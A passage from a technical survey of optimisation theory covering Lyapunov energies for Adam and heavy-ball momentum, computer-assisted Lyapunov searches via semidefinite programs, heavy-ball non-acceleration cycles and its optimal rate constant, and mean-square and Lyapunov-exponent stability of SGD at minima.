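where Sᵢ(x) is the mean squared mini-batch gradient. Anas Barakat, Pascal Bianchi and colleagues have studied Adam through equations of this kind.

A natural energy is the excess loss plus a kinetic term in which each parameter has its own weight:

V = f(x) − f* + (1/(2a)) Σ mᵢ²/√(sᵢ + ε).

The products of mᵢ and ∂ᵢf cancel, as they do for heavy ball. What remains is the friction term −Σ mᵢ²/√(sᵢ + ε) and a term from the changing sᵢ. When sᵢ falls, the step size rises and so does the kinetic term. Since Sᵢ is never negative, sᵢ falls at most at the rate bsᵢ, which gives

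dV/dt ≤ −(1 − b/(4a)) Σ mᵢ²/√(sᵢ + ε).

The energy never rises if b ≤ 4a. The usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 give b/(4a) = 0.0025, well within this bound. For b < 4a, the drift vanishes only where m = 0, and the state can stay there only if ∇f = 0. As with gradient flow, LaSalle's principle then implies only that every bounded trajectory approaches the set of points where ∇f = 0.

This conclusion applies to Adam itself only if β₁ and β₂ approach 1 as the learning rate falls, so that the averages cover many steps. If β₂ stays fixed, s keeps fluctuating, and its fluctuations correlate with the gradient. In the extreme case β₁ = β₂ = 0 with negligible ε, each step has length η and its direction depends only on the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is 20 for one mini-batch in ten and −1 for the others, its mean is 1.1, so the parameter should decrease, but nine steps in ten increase it.

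## Searching for a Lyapunov function by computer, and proving that none exists

Most of the Lyapunov functions discussed so far began as guesses refined by hand. For a method with exact gradients and constant settings, a computer can search a whole family of candidates at once, and it can also prove that the family contains no Lyapunov function for a given rate. A convergence proof outside the family may still exist, and ruling that out requires finding a loss on which the method fails to converge. Researchers have found such losses for every heavy-ball tuning that is much faster than gradient descent on quadratics, and in 2026 this work led to the best rate that heavy ball can guarantee when κ is large.

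### Turning the search into a semidefinite program

The easiest case is a linear system ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ, such as heavy ball on the quadratic λx²/2 with state ξₖ = (xₖ, xₖ₋₁). Let V(ξ) = ξᵀPξ, where P is an unknown symmetric matrix. V is positive away from zero if all eigenvalues of P are positive, and V(ξₖ₊₁) ≤ ρ²V(ξₖ) if ρ²P − AᵀPA has no negative eigenvalues. For a fixed ρ, both matrices are linear in the entries of P, so finding a suitable P is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves reliably when the matrices are small. Repeating the search with smaller values of ρ locates the best rate.

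For a general loss, the gradient is not a linear function of the state, and there are infinitely many L-smooth, μ-strongly convex losses. But a proof about one step uses only the position xᵢ, gradient gᵢ and loss value fᵢ at a few points, such as xₖ, xₖ₊₁ and x*. The search can therefore run over lists of triples (xᵢ, gᵢ, fᵢ), provided that each list comes from some loss in the class.

Adrien Taylor, Julien Hendrickx and François Glineur proved in 2017 which lists those are. An L-smooth, μ-strongly convex loss fits the list if and only if every pair i, j satisfies

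fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (μ/2)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ − μ(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²/(2(L − μ)).

These are the interpolation inequalities. A list can satisfy the more familiar tangent inequality and descent lemma even though no convex loss fits it. For example, let μ = 0 and L = 1, and take the list with value 0 and slope 0 at x = 0, and value 0 and slope ½ at x = 1. The tangent inequality and descent lemma hold in both directions. But the zero slope at x = 0 would make 0 the lowest value of a convex loss, while the slope of ½ at x = 1 would make the loss negative just to the left of 1. The interpolation inequality excludes this list because it requires a value of at least 1/8 at x = 1. A search that used only the weaker inequalities would allow lists like this one, so it could return a rate slower than the true one.

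Now write each interpolation inequality as Iᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and look for multipliers νᵢⱼ ≥ 0 such that

ρ²V(ξₖ) − V(ξₖ₊₁) − Σ νᵢⱼIᵢⱼ ≥ 0

for all vectors and values, whether or not a loss fits them. If such multipliers exist, then V(ξₖ₊₁) ≤ ρ²V(ξₖ) on every loss in the class, because there the Iᵢⱼ are non-negative. The left side is linear in the values fᵢ and quadratic in the positions and gradients. The values therefore have to cancel, and the matrix of the quadratic part must have no negative eigenvalue. The multipliers and the coefficients of V both enter linearly, so this is again a semidefinite program.

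### Gradient descent worked through

Take V = ‖d‖² with d = x − x*, and let g = ∇f(x). Only the points x and x* matter, which leaves two interpolation inequalities. The loss values cancel only if both have the same multiplier. Adding the two and multiplying by L − μ gives

S = (μ + L)gᵀd − μL‖d‖² − ‖g‖² ≥ 0,

which is the inequality behind the earlier proof for the squared distance. With one multiplier ν for S, the expression that must be non-negative is

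ρ²‖d‖² − ‖d − ηg‖² − νS = (ρ² − 1 + νμL)‖d‖² + (2η − ν(μ + L))gᵀd + (ν − η²)‖g‖².

Choose ν = η², so that the last term vanishes. The middle term can have either sign, so it has to vanish as well, and this forces η = 2/(μ + L). The first term is then non-negative exactly when ρ² ≥ 1 − 4μL/(μ + L)², so the smallest possible ρ is

ρ = (L − μ)/(L + μ) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

For smaller learning rates, ν = 2η(1 − ημ)/(L − μ) gives ρ = 1 − ημ. The program is infeasible for any smaller ρ. In this case the method itself is also no faster, because on the loss μ‖x‖²/2 each step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by exactly 1 − ημ.

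### The tools and what they have found

In *Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods*, Taylor, Van Scoy and Lessard (2018) carried out this search for methods with memory. Their V combines a quadratic form in recent positions and gradients with a weighted sum of recent loss values. For heavy ball, the unknown matrix is 4 × 4 regardless of how many parameters the model has, because V uses the same coefficients for every coordinate. They proved that the program is feasible if and only if some Lyapunov function of this form works in every dimension.

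Their method combines two older ones. In 2016, Laurent Lessard, Benjamin Recht and Andrew Packard applied integral quadratic constraints, a tool from control engineering, to optimisation. This approach treats the optimisation algorithm as a linear system connected to the unknown gradient, and describes the gradient only by quadratic inequalities such as S ≥ 0. The 2016 version uses no loss values and only some of the interpolation inequalities, so it can miss a valid proof. Performance estimation, which Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle introduced in 2014, fixes a number of steps and searches for the loss and starting point with the worst outcome. With the interpolation inequalities it gives exact bounds, but the program to be solved grows with the number of steps. The Lyapunov search needs to consider only one step, and its result applies to a run of any length.

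*Automated tight Lyapunov analysis for first-order methods* (Upadhyaya, Banert and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to sums of several losses, some of which may be non-smooth. It again gives a condition that is necessary and sufficient when the dimension is large enough. One test case was the Chambolle–Pock method, which alternates between two parts of a loss. When its two step sizes are equal and its extrapolation is set to the usual value, the traditional proof requires the step sizes to be below 1. The search found proofs for step sizes up to 1.15.

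AutoLyap, which Upadhyaya, Das Gupta and colleagues (2025) present in *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods*, packages this work for Python and Julia. The user specifies the class of losses, the method and the kind of bound, and the software builds and solves the program. For methods whose settings change during the run, it searches for a different V at every step, and the size of the program grows only linearly with the number of steps. For ten steps of Nesterov's method on convex losses with L = η = 1, it returns

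f(x₁₀) − f* ≤ 0.01103‖x₀ − x*‖².

The hand-made energy Aₖ(f(xₖ) − f*) + ½‖zₖ − x*‖² gives a constant of 0.0142 for the same run if Aₖ grows as fast as the proof allows. The computed bound is about 22% smaller, but it is a numerical result for ten steps. A person or a computer algebra system still has to turn the matrices into a formula that holds for any number of steps.

For differential equations, the search can be done symbolically. Tabei and Tanaka (2025), in *Computer-Assisted Search for Differential Equations Corresponding to Optimization Methods*, started from a recipe that builds Lyapunov functions through a sequence of integrations by parts and convexity inequalities. They had a computer algebra system try all combinations of the choices the recipe leaves open. The search recovered the rates e^(−2μt) for gradient flow, 1/t² for friction 3/t and e^(−√μt) for friction 2√μ, and found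 some new ones. For example, it gives the rate e^(−μt/(1−1/κ)) for the equation ẋ − (1/L)∇²f(x)ẋ + ∇f(x) = 0, though for κ above 2 this guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary gradient flow.

The search can use only the proof steps available to it, so the rate it found for friction r/t on strongly convex losses was weaker than one Su and colleagues had already proved by hand.

### What an infeasible program rules out

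An infeasible semidefinite program has the same limitation. It rules out only Lyapunov functions with the chosen form, memory and rate. A function with a longer memory, or one that is not quadratic, may still work. For example, when Taylor and colleagues required the quadratic form and the loss weights to be positive separately, the search no longer recovered the rates of the full program. The better functions can contain negative terms, because V has to be positive only for positions, gradients and values that come from a loss in the class.

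A run that never approaches the minimum is a much stronger obstacle. Suppose that on one loss in the class the method cycles through three states, none of them the minimum. If a function V strictly decreased at every step away from the minimum, it would be smaller after three steps, but the method would be back at the same state, where V has the same value. So no such V exists, quadratic or otherwise, and convergence for the class can't be proved by any other method either. Likewise, a run that converges slowly rules out every proof of a faster rate.

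### Heavy ball on quadratics and beyond

On the quadratic λx²/2, the speed of heavy ball depends on the roots of z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β. If the roots are complex, both have modulus √β, and the distance shrinks in the long run by √β per step. Polyak's tuning makes β as small as possible while keeping the modulus at √β for every curvature between μ and L:

η = 4/(√L + √μ)², β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))², with rate (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

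For κ = 25 the rate is 0.667, against 0.923 for gradient descent.

The tuning fails on other losses in the same class. Let μ = 1 and L = 25, so that η = 1/9 and β = 4/9. Consider the loss in one variable whose slope is 24.5x for x ≥ −4 and 7x − 70 for x < −4. Its curvature is 24.5 or 7, both within the allowed range, and its minimum is at 0. The slopes at −11, −4 and 10 are −147, −98 and 245. If heavy ball has just moved from −4 to 10, its next position is

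10 − 245/9 + (4/9)·14 = −11.

It moves from −11 to −4, then to 10, and so on forever. A run that starts close to 0 does converge, because the loss is quadratic there. Lessard, Recht and Packard found the first example of this kind, also at κ = 25.

One could hope that a slightly more cautious tuning would avoid the problem and keep most of the speed. Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, proved that it does not. They looked for losses of two variables on which heavy ball visits the K corners of a regular polygon in order. The update determines the gradient at each corner, and the interpolation inequalities then decide whether a loss with those gradients exists. With v = ημ and q = cos(2π/K), it exists exactly when

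v² − 2(β − q + (1 − βq)/κ)v + (2/κ)(1 − q)(1 + β² − 2βq) ≤ 0,

provided that the tuning converges on quadratics. For Polyak's tuning at κ = 25 and a triangle, the left side is about −0.011, so a cycle exists.

Each K covers one region of tunings, and together the regions cover every tuning whose rate on quadratics is better than 1 − C/κ, for a sufficiently large constant C. So every tuning either fails to converge on some loss or has a worst-case rate no better than 1 − C/κ, the same dependence on κ as gradient descent. The result still holds under small changes to the starting point, the settings and the gradients.

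Polygon cycles need two dimensions, so they left open whether heavy ball accelerates on losses of one variable. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) showed in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* that it does not, having first published the result in a blog post in July 2026. The heavy-ball update is linear in the positions and gradients, so a cycle and its gradients still obey the update when projected onto a line. In one dimension, the interpolation inequalities require only that, once the points are sorted, the slope of the gradient between neighbours lies between μ and L. The projection of an arbitrary polygon may violate this condition, but Fotopoulos and colleagues proved that, whenever the polygon cycle exists, they can rotate the polygon so that its projection satisfies it. Apart from a shift, the points −11, −4 and 10 are the projection of an equilateral triangle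 rotated by about 19 degrees.

They formalised the construction in the proof checker Lean, though the final step to non-acceleration uses the two-dimensional theorem. They also found cycles that skip corners, for tunings where no cycle visits the corners in order. Cycles are therefore known for more tunings than the polygon formula gives.

### The constant 8

These results limit heavy ball to a rate of the form 1 − c/κ, where c is bounded. For gradient descent with its best learning rate, c is 2κ/(κ + 1), which tends to 2 as κ grows. For heavy ball, earlier proofs had placed the limit of the best c between 2 and 100/3. *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Hernanz, November 2026) shows that, in two or more dimensions, the best worst-case rate over all constant tunings approaches 1 − 8/κ. The limit is therefore 8, which makes the best heavy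 ball four times faster than gradient descent as κ grows. The AI system Claude Opus 5.5 produced the paper's arguments, programs and text under Hernanz's direction.

The lower bound on the rate weighs two kinds of loss against each other. On the flattest quadratic, μ‖x‖²/2, a real root r = 1 − c/κ of the polynomial above satisfies

ηL/(1 − β/r) = c.

For large κ, c is therefore close to L times the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), and a tuning with c below 8 is slower than 1 − 8/κ on this quadratic. If c is above 8, the obstacle is a spiral, a decaying version of the polygon cycle. Treat the plane as the complex numbers, set L = 1 and suppose that xₜ = rᵗe^(iθt). The update then requires the gradient (a + ib)xₜ, which is the position scaled by a and b and turned by a fixed angle. No quadratic can produce the turn, since its Hessian is symmetric. Other convex losses can, but the interpolation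 inequalities limit it to roughly

|b| ≤ a(1 − a)tan(θ/2).

Let X = 1 − β/r and write 1 − cos θ = 2Xw for some w > 0. When X is small and κ is large, the update gives a ≈ 4w/c and |b| ≈ 2√(Xw)/c, while tan(θ/2) ≈ √(Xw). Substituting these turns the limit into

c(2w − 1) ≥ 8w².

Some w satisfies this only if c is at least 8, the minimum of 8w²/(2w − 1), which occurs at w = 1. The corresponding spiral has a = ½, half the largest curvature. So every tuning with c above 8 has a loss on which heavy ball spirals in at a rate of only 1 − 8/κ, and raising c does not help. Hernanz's full proof covers every κ and every pair of real settings, and chooses the angle so that the spiral turns by 1/K of a circle per step.

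For the matching upper bound, Hernanz gives an explicit tuning for κ ≥ 400. Let s = 1/√κ and C = 8 − 64s. Then

r = 1 − C/κ, β = r(r − 4s), ηL = Cs(4 + Cs).

The momentum is close to Polyak's, but the learning rate is smaller by a factor of about √κ/8. With φ(x) = f(x) − (μ/2)‖x − x*‖² and L = 1, the Lyapunov function is approximately

V = f(xₜ₋₁) − f* + ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²/(2η) + ½(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)ᵀ∇φ(xₜ₋₁) + 2s‖∇φ(xₜ₋₁)‖².

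This is a discrete form of the particle's mechanical energy plus two corrections. The proof that V shrinks by a factor of r² per step follows the gradient-descent example. It uses one interpolation inequality between successive iterates, with multiplier r², and one between the iterate and the minimiser, with multiplier 1 − r². No other multipliers for this pair cancel the loss values.

The remaining condition is that a 4 × 4 matrix has no negative eigenvalue. V has six unknown coefficients. Three are determined by the fact that the quadratic μ‖x‖²/2 attains the rate exactly. A semidefinite solver gave numerical values for the other three at several κ. Fitting polynomials in s to these values and rounding the coefficients gave exact formulas. Checking the matrix for all κ ≥ 400 then reduces to showing that a few polynomials in s have no root on an interval, which can be done in exact arithmetic.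 The numerical search was used only to find the formulas, so its rounding errors do not affect the proof.

### The numbers at κ = 400 and κ = 10,000

At κ = 400, s is 0.05 and C is 4.8, so r = 1 − 4.8/400 = 0.988. At κ = 10,000, C is 7.36. The table gives the guaranteed long-run factor by which the distance to the minimiser shrinks at each step, and the number of steps needed for a thousandfold reduction from this factor alone.

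| Method | κ = 400: ηL, β | Factor | Steps | κ = 10,000: ηL, β | Factor | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.995, 0 | 0.9950 | 1,382 | 1.9998, 0 | 0.99980 | 34,539 |
| Heavy ball, Hernanz's tuning | 1.018, 0.779 | 0.9880 | 573 | 0.300, 0.959 | 0.99926 | 9,383 |
| Limit for heavy ball, 1 − 8/κ | – | 0.9800 | 342 | – | 0.99920 | 8,632 |
| Nesterov's method | 1, 0.905 | 0.9747 | 270 | 1, 0.980 | 0.99499 | 1,375 |
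| Heavy ball, Polyak's tuning, quadratics only | 3.628, 0.819 | 0.9048 | 70 | 3.921, 0.961 | 0.98020 | 346 |

The tuning given by Hernanz's formula is 2.4 times faster than gradient descent at κ = 400 and 3.7 times faster at κ = 10,000, but other tunings are faster at finite κ. At κ = 400, Hernanz also certifies ηL = 1.083 and β = 0.812, which give c = 6.17, compared with 4.8 for the formula. Numerical spirals suggest that no tuning exceeds c = 6.5 there. At κ = 10,000, Hernanz certifies a tuning with c = 7.55, and the spirals suggest a limit of 7.66.

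The heavy-ball bound also has a constant factor in front, which the gradient descent bound lacks. For a start at rest, including that factor raises the number of steps guaranteed to be enough from 573 to 991 at κ = 400, and from 9,383 to 18,916 at κ = 10,000. Heavy ball keeps its advantage, but much of this advantage appears only in long runs.

Nesterov's method outperforms every heavy-ball tuning in the worst case because it evaluates the gradient at the extrapolated point. At κ = 10,000, it needs about a seventh as many steps as heavy ball with Hernanz's tuning.

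### What a practitioner can take from worst-case results

A worst-case rate holds for every loss in the class, and a method may converge much faster on a particular loss. Polyak's tuning loses its guarantee at κ = 9 + 4√5, or about 17.9, but on a loss close to a quadratic it may still converge in 70 steps when the safe tuning takes hundreds. The theorems show that the guarantee on quadratics does not extend to general strongly convex losses. A much smaller learning rate or Nesterov's method can provide a guarantee for that wider class.

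The polygon formula limits the learning rate for the common choice β = 0.9. On quadratics, heavy ball with this momentum converges for every η below 3.8/L. At κ = 10,000 and η = 0.8/L, however, the formula is negative for K = 9, so there is a strongly convex loss on which the method cycles through nine points forever. Below about 0.74/L, the method converges on the whole class. If a full-gradient run oscillates at a constant amplitude with η between about 0.74/L and 3.8/L, lowering η is a reasonable first response.

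The losses with spirals are not twice differentiable at the minimiser, and Hernanz explains why they can't be. Near a minimiser with a continuous Hessian, the loss looks more and more like a quadratic as the iterates approach, so a run that converges eventually does so at the quadratic rate. Along a spiral, the gradient keeps the same angle to the position at every scale, and a quadratic approximation cannot have that angle. The constant 8 may therefore be pessimistic for smoother losses, but this is an open question.

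Cycles, by contrast, stay at a fixed distance from the minimiser, so smoothing the loss near the minimum does not remove them. Goujaud and colleagues extend their non-acceleration result to losses with additional smoothness. With an aggressive tuning, a run on such a loss may therefore converge quickly from one starting point and never converge from another. A run could begin with a cautious tuning and switch to Polyak's near the minimum, but these theorems cover only constant settings.

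They also assume exact gradients and strong convexity, and Hernanz notes that they do not directly describe the stochastic training of neural networks. For a network that fits its data, even which minima SGD can stay at depends on how curvature varies between mini-batches, and no inequality about the average loss captures that variation.

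## Testing which minima SGD can stay at

Large networks usually have many minima that fit the training data perfectly, and a proof that the loss goes to zero does not identify which one SGD reaches. Depending on the learning rate and batch size, SGD moves away from some of these minima even when it starts very close to them. To test whether SGD can stay at a minimum, one can approximate the loss near it by a quadratic and check whether small deviations shrink.

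### A product of random matrices

Let x* fit every training example exactly, so that every mini-batch gradient is zero there. Near x*, the mini-batch gradient at step k is approximately Hₖ(x − x*), where Hₖ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of that mini-batch's loss at x*. The deviation d = x − x* therefore obeys

dₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ)dₖ.

Each step multiplies the deviation by an independent random matrix. If the loss of every example is flat in some direction, the deviation in that direction never changes and SGD stays at a neighbouring perfect fit, so only the other directions matter for stability.

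The deviation can shrink in two senses. Under mean-square stability, the average of ‖dₖ‖² over all possible runs stays bounded. The matrix M = E[ddᵀ] contains these averages, and each step changes it by the linear map

M → E[(I − ηH)M(I − ηH)],

where H is a random mini-batch Hessian. The eigenvalues of this map determine whether M grows.

The other test concerns individual runs. It uses the Lyapunov exponent

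Λ = lim (1/k) log‖(I − ηHₖ)⋯(I − ηH₁)‖.

Chemnitz and colleagues apply the Furstenberg–Kesten theorem to SGD to show that this limit exists and is the same for almost every sequence of mini-batches. If Λ is negative, almost every run of the linearised system converges to x* exponentially fast.

The logarithm is concave, so E log‖d‖ ≤ ½ log E‖d‖². If the mean square shrinks exponentially, the Lyapunov exponent is therefore negative. A negative exponent does not imply that the mean square shrinks, because a few very large deviations can dominate the mean square while nearly all runs converge.

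### Curvature 1 or 3 at equal odds

In an example with one parameter, each mini-batch has curvature 1 or 3 with equal probability, so a step multiplies d by 1 − η or 1 − 3η.

| Test | Condition | Learning rates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-square stability | ½[(1 − η)² + (1 − 3η)²] = 1 − 4η + 5η² < 1 | η < 0.8 |
| Full-batch gradient descent, curvature 2 | \|1 − 2η\| < 1 | η < 1 |
| Negative Lyapunov exponent | ½ log\|(1 − η)(1 − 3η)\| < 0 | η < 4/3 |

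At η = 1.1 the two factors are −0.1 and −2.3. The exponent is about −0.73, and a run that draws each curvature ten times in 20 steps ends with 0.0000004 of its initial deviation. The mean square, however, grows by a factor of 2.65 per step and is 290 million times larger after 20 steps. About 96% of this comes from the one run in a million that draws curvature 3 every time. Only about 2% of runs end farther from the minimum than they began.

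*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of curvatures at η = 1. SGD then reaches the minimum exactly the first time it draws curvature 1, yet the mean squared distance to the minimum doubles at every step.

Both tests correspond to Lyapunov functions. The mean-square test uses V = d², which rises on average at η = 1.1. But V = √|d| falls on average, by a factor of (√0.1 + √2.3)/2 ≈ 0.92. In one dimension, the exponent E log|1 − ηh|, where h is the random curvature, is negative exactly when some positive power of |d| falls on average. This is because the exponent is the derivative of E|1 − ηh|^q with respect to q at q = 0. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that d converges to zero in probability exactly when this exponent is negative, whatever the distribution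 of h.

### From a sufficient condition to the exact mean-square limit

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, used mean-square stability to explain why SGD leaves some perfect fits. Let Hᵢ be the Hessian of example i at x*, let H̄ be the average of the Hᵢ over all n examples, and let S = (1/n) Σ Hᵢ² − H̄² measure their spread. For batch size B, define

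p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/B in a large data set. Their theorem states that x* is mean-square stable if the largest eigenvalue of

(I − ηH̄)² + pη²S

is at most 1. In one dimension the condition is also necessary. This matrix is the average of (I − ηHₖ)², so the condition means that V = ‖d‖² never rises on average.

The condition implies two simpler bounds. The sharpness must be at most 2/η, as for gradient descent, and the non-uniformity s, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of S, must be at most 1/(η√p). Wu and colleagues illustrate the second bound with a loss that has two training examples and two minima. At x = 0 both examples have curvature 2. At x = 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. Gradient descent with η = 0.7 can therefore stay at either minimum. When SGD started 0.00001 away from x = 1 with the same learning rate, it converged to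 x = 0. Both tests are consistent with this result, since at x = 1 the mean square grows by a factor of 1.75 per step and the exponent is +0.18.

They found the same effect in a network trained by gradient descent at η = 0.1 on pictures of clothing, some with random labels. The non-uniformity at the solution was 51.7, and the bound is roughly 10 for batch size 1, 20 for batch size 4 and 100 for batch size 100. When they switched to SGD at the same learning rate, the run left the solution with batch sizes 1 and 4 but stayed there with batch size 100.

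In more than one dimension, the condition can be too strict because it fixes V = ‖d‖². Suppose two examples have curvatures 1 and 3 along almost parallel directions. With batch size 1, the condition of Wu and colleagues requires η ≤ 2/3, but the true mean-square limit is close to 0.8, as in one dimension. Between the two limits, a different quadratic function dᵀPd decreases on average. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Chao Ma and Lexing Ying, 2021) gives an exact condition and also treats moments higher than the second. The exact condition is a maximisation over all possible second-moment matrices M, which is hard to solve or interpret.

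Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, turned that maximisation into an eigenvalue problem. They write one step as M → M − 2ηC(M) + η²D(M), with

C(M) = ½(H̄M + MH̄), D(M) = (1 − p)H̄MH̄ + (p/n) Σ HᵢMHᵢ.

Let ν be the largest number for which D(M) = νC(M) has a solution with C(M) ≠ 0. Outside the flat directions, the mean square stays bounded if and only if

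η ≤ 2/ν,

and it goes to zero if η < 2/ν. The theorem assumes that the loss is twice differentiable at x*, that every example has zero gradient and no negative curvature there, and that SGD draws each batch uniformly, without repeats, and independently of earlier ones. The main difficulty in the proof is that a second-moment matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, whereas an arbitrary solution M might. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the largest ν always has a solution without negative eigenvalues.

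In one dimension, with mean curvature a and variance s² across examples, the limit is

η = 2a/(a² + ps²).

The two-example problem with a perfect fit at x = 2 has a = 2.5 and s = 1.5, which gives the limit of 0.59 found earlier.

For a network with D parameters, computing ν involves matrices with D² rows, so Mulayoff and Michaeli computed a lower bound on ν. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, starting from large weights so that nearby minima were unstable. For batch sizes 1 and 2, the lower bound at the final minima matched 2/η over a wide range of learning rates, so SGD had stopped at the mean-square limit.

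### How the batch size enters

Mulayoff and Michaeli show that SGD has the same mean-square limit as a method that, at each step, uses a single random example with probability p and all the examples otherwise. The batch size affects the limit only through p. The limit never falls as the batch grows, and moderate batches bring it close to gradient descent's.

The Lyapunov exponent can behave in the opposite way. The table gives both limits for a large data set in which half the examples have curvature 1 and half have curvature 3.

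| Batch size | Mean-square limit on η | Exponent negative for η below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| All examples | 1 | 1 |

According to the exponent test, SGD with small batches can converge at learning rates too large for gradient descent. Mulayoff and Michaeli object that extensive experiments by other researchers have not shown this. The example suggests one possible reason: at η = 1.1 and batch size 1, drawing curvature 3 five times in a row multiplies the deviation by 64, which on a real loss may take the parameters out of the region where the quadratic is accurate.

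The learning rates with a negative exponent need not form a single interval. At the minimum with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8, the exponent is negative up to η = 0.56, positive up to 4.70, and negative again up to 5.26. In the last range, a step on one example nearly removes the deviation from the minimum, which offsets the large overshoot from a step on the other. The learning rates that give mean-square stability always form a single interval.

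Momentum also interacts with the batch size. For heavy ball with mini-batch curvature of mean a and variance s², the second-moment recursion gives the limit

η = 2a(1 − β²)/((1 − β)a² + (1 + β)s²).

With exact gradients, heavy ball is stable at a minimum for learning rates η up to 2(1 + β)/a, where a is the mean curvature. If the variance s² of the curvature dominates, the limit is about 2a(1 − β)/s². The effective learning rate η/(1 − β) then has the same limit as plain SGD's learning rate, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also finds. If the curvature is 1 or 3 with equal probability and β = 0.9, the limit on η is 0.33, compared with 0.8 for plain SGD and 1.9 for full-batch heavy ball.

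### Which perfect fits SGD can reach

The mean-square theorems describe the linearised system. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, prove a result about SGD on the actual loss. They consider a network with a single numerical output, trained at batch size 1 with a loss such as squared error, and assume that:

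- at every perfect fit, the gradients of the network's output on the N training examples are linearly independent, so the perfect fits form a smooth surface;
- the random starting point has a distribution, such as a Gaussian, that gives probability zero to exactly the sets of zero volume;
- no update map sends a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume.

The minimum x* must also satisfy two conditions that hold for almost all choices of the gradients. No example may have a squared gradient length of exactly 1/η or 2/η, and the examples must not split into two groups whose gradients are orthogonal to each other.

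If Λ < 0 at such a minimum, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a point in any given neighbourhood of x* on the surface. If Λ > 0, x* has a neighbourhood in which SGD converges with probability zero. A minimum that fails the mean-square test can therefore still be a limit of SGD, but the theorem does not give the probability of this.

The proof of the unstable case constructs a Lyapunov function near the surface. A one-dimensional analogue is a negative power of the distance |d| from the minimum, such as V = 1/√|d|. At the minimum with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8 and η = 0.7, V falls by about 7% per step on average. Since V is largest near the minimum, runs drift away from it.

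Chemnitz and Engel also show that Λ depends only on the inner products between the examples' gradients, so products of N × N matrices are enough to compute it, however many parameters the network has. They leave open how Λ changes during training.

### Quadratic models of a language model

In July 2026, Meterez and colleagues tested how well a quadratic can replace the loss of a language model. They used Adam to train a network of 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of web text, with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences and a cosine learning-rate decay. After each tenth of the run, they saved the parameters and continued training on a simplified loss for another tenth of the token budget.

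One simplification replaced the network with its linear approximation at the saved point but kept the cross-entropy loss. The other also replaced the loss with a quadratic. Meterez and colleagues then evaluated the resulting parameters on the true loss. The table shows how long each prediction of the loss decrease stayed within 10% of the real one, as a percentage of the full budget. The maximum is 10%.

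| Training completed at the start | Quadratic, batch 1 / 64 / 1,024 | Linearised network, batch 1 / 64 / 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 2.3 |
| 70% | 1.0 / 1.9 / 4.8 | 4.5 / 3.5 / 7.7 |
| 90% | 9.0 / 8.4 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 / 10.0 |

The quadratic model works well late in training but fails early. The falling learning rate may explain part of the late success. The simplified models tracked the real run very poorly when the learning rate stayed constant and the researchers averaged the parameters over recent steps.

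They also tested stability directly. At saved points, they froze Adam's step size for each parameter and ran SGD with these fixed scalings on the quadratic, multiplying the learning rate and batch size by factors from ¼ to 4. They ran each setting with ten random orderings of the data and counted how many runs diverged.

The one-dimensional formula predicts the pattern to expect. With p ≈ 1/B, the mean-square condition becomes

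ηa + (η/B)(s²/a) < 2.

At small batch sizes the second term dominates, so stability depends only on the ratio η/B, while at large batch sizes it depends only on η. As predicted, the boundary between stable and diverging runs followed a constant η/B at batch sizes 1 and 64, and a constant η at 1,024. Halving the learning rate always made the original setting stable, so the original learning rate was at most twice the largest stable one.

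Some settings were stable but became unstable when η and B were both halved. This can't happen if the original setting is mean-square stable, because halving both keeps η/B fixed and lowers η. Meterez and colleagues therefore suggest that training sometimes has a negative Lyapunov exponent without being mean-square stable. The results also depend on removing the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature; otherwise, nearly all settings diverged after a single large spike.

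### Where the linear tests stop applying

When some mini-batches have negative curvature, a negative exponent doesn't guarantee that the point is a minimum. Suppose the curvature is 1.5 or −2 with equal probability at a point where every mini-batch gradient vanishes. The average curvature is −0.25, so the point is a maximum of the loss along this direction and gradient descent leaves it. At η = 0.5, SGD multiplies the deviation by 0.25 or 2 at each step. The exponent is negative, so typical runs converge to the maximum, even though the mean square deviation roughly doubles at each step.

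Ziyin and colleagues show that SGD can be attracted to saddle points in this way. Symmetries, such as those between interchangeable neurons, make these saddles common in neural networks. A negative exponent alone is therefore not evidence that SGD has found a minimum. Meterez and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the part of the Hessian that can have negative eigenvalues. In the full Hessian, rescaled by Adam's step sizes, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and larger at 1,024.

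Around a minimum that does not fit every example, SGD keeps fluctuating. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the same limit 2/ν still determines whether the fluctuations stay bounded in the curved directions, provided no example has negative curvature. In one dimension, with gradient variance σ² at the minimum, the mean squared deviation settles at

ηpσ²/(2a − η(a² + ps²)).

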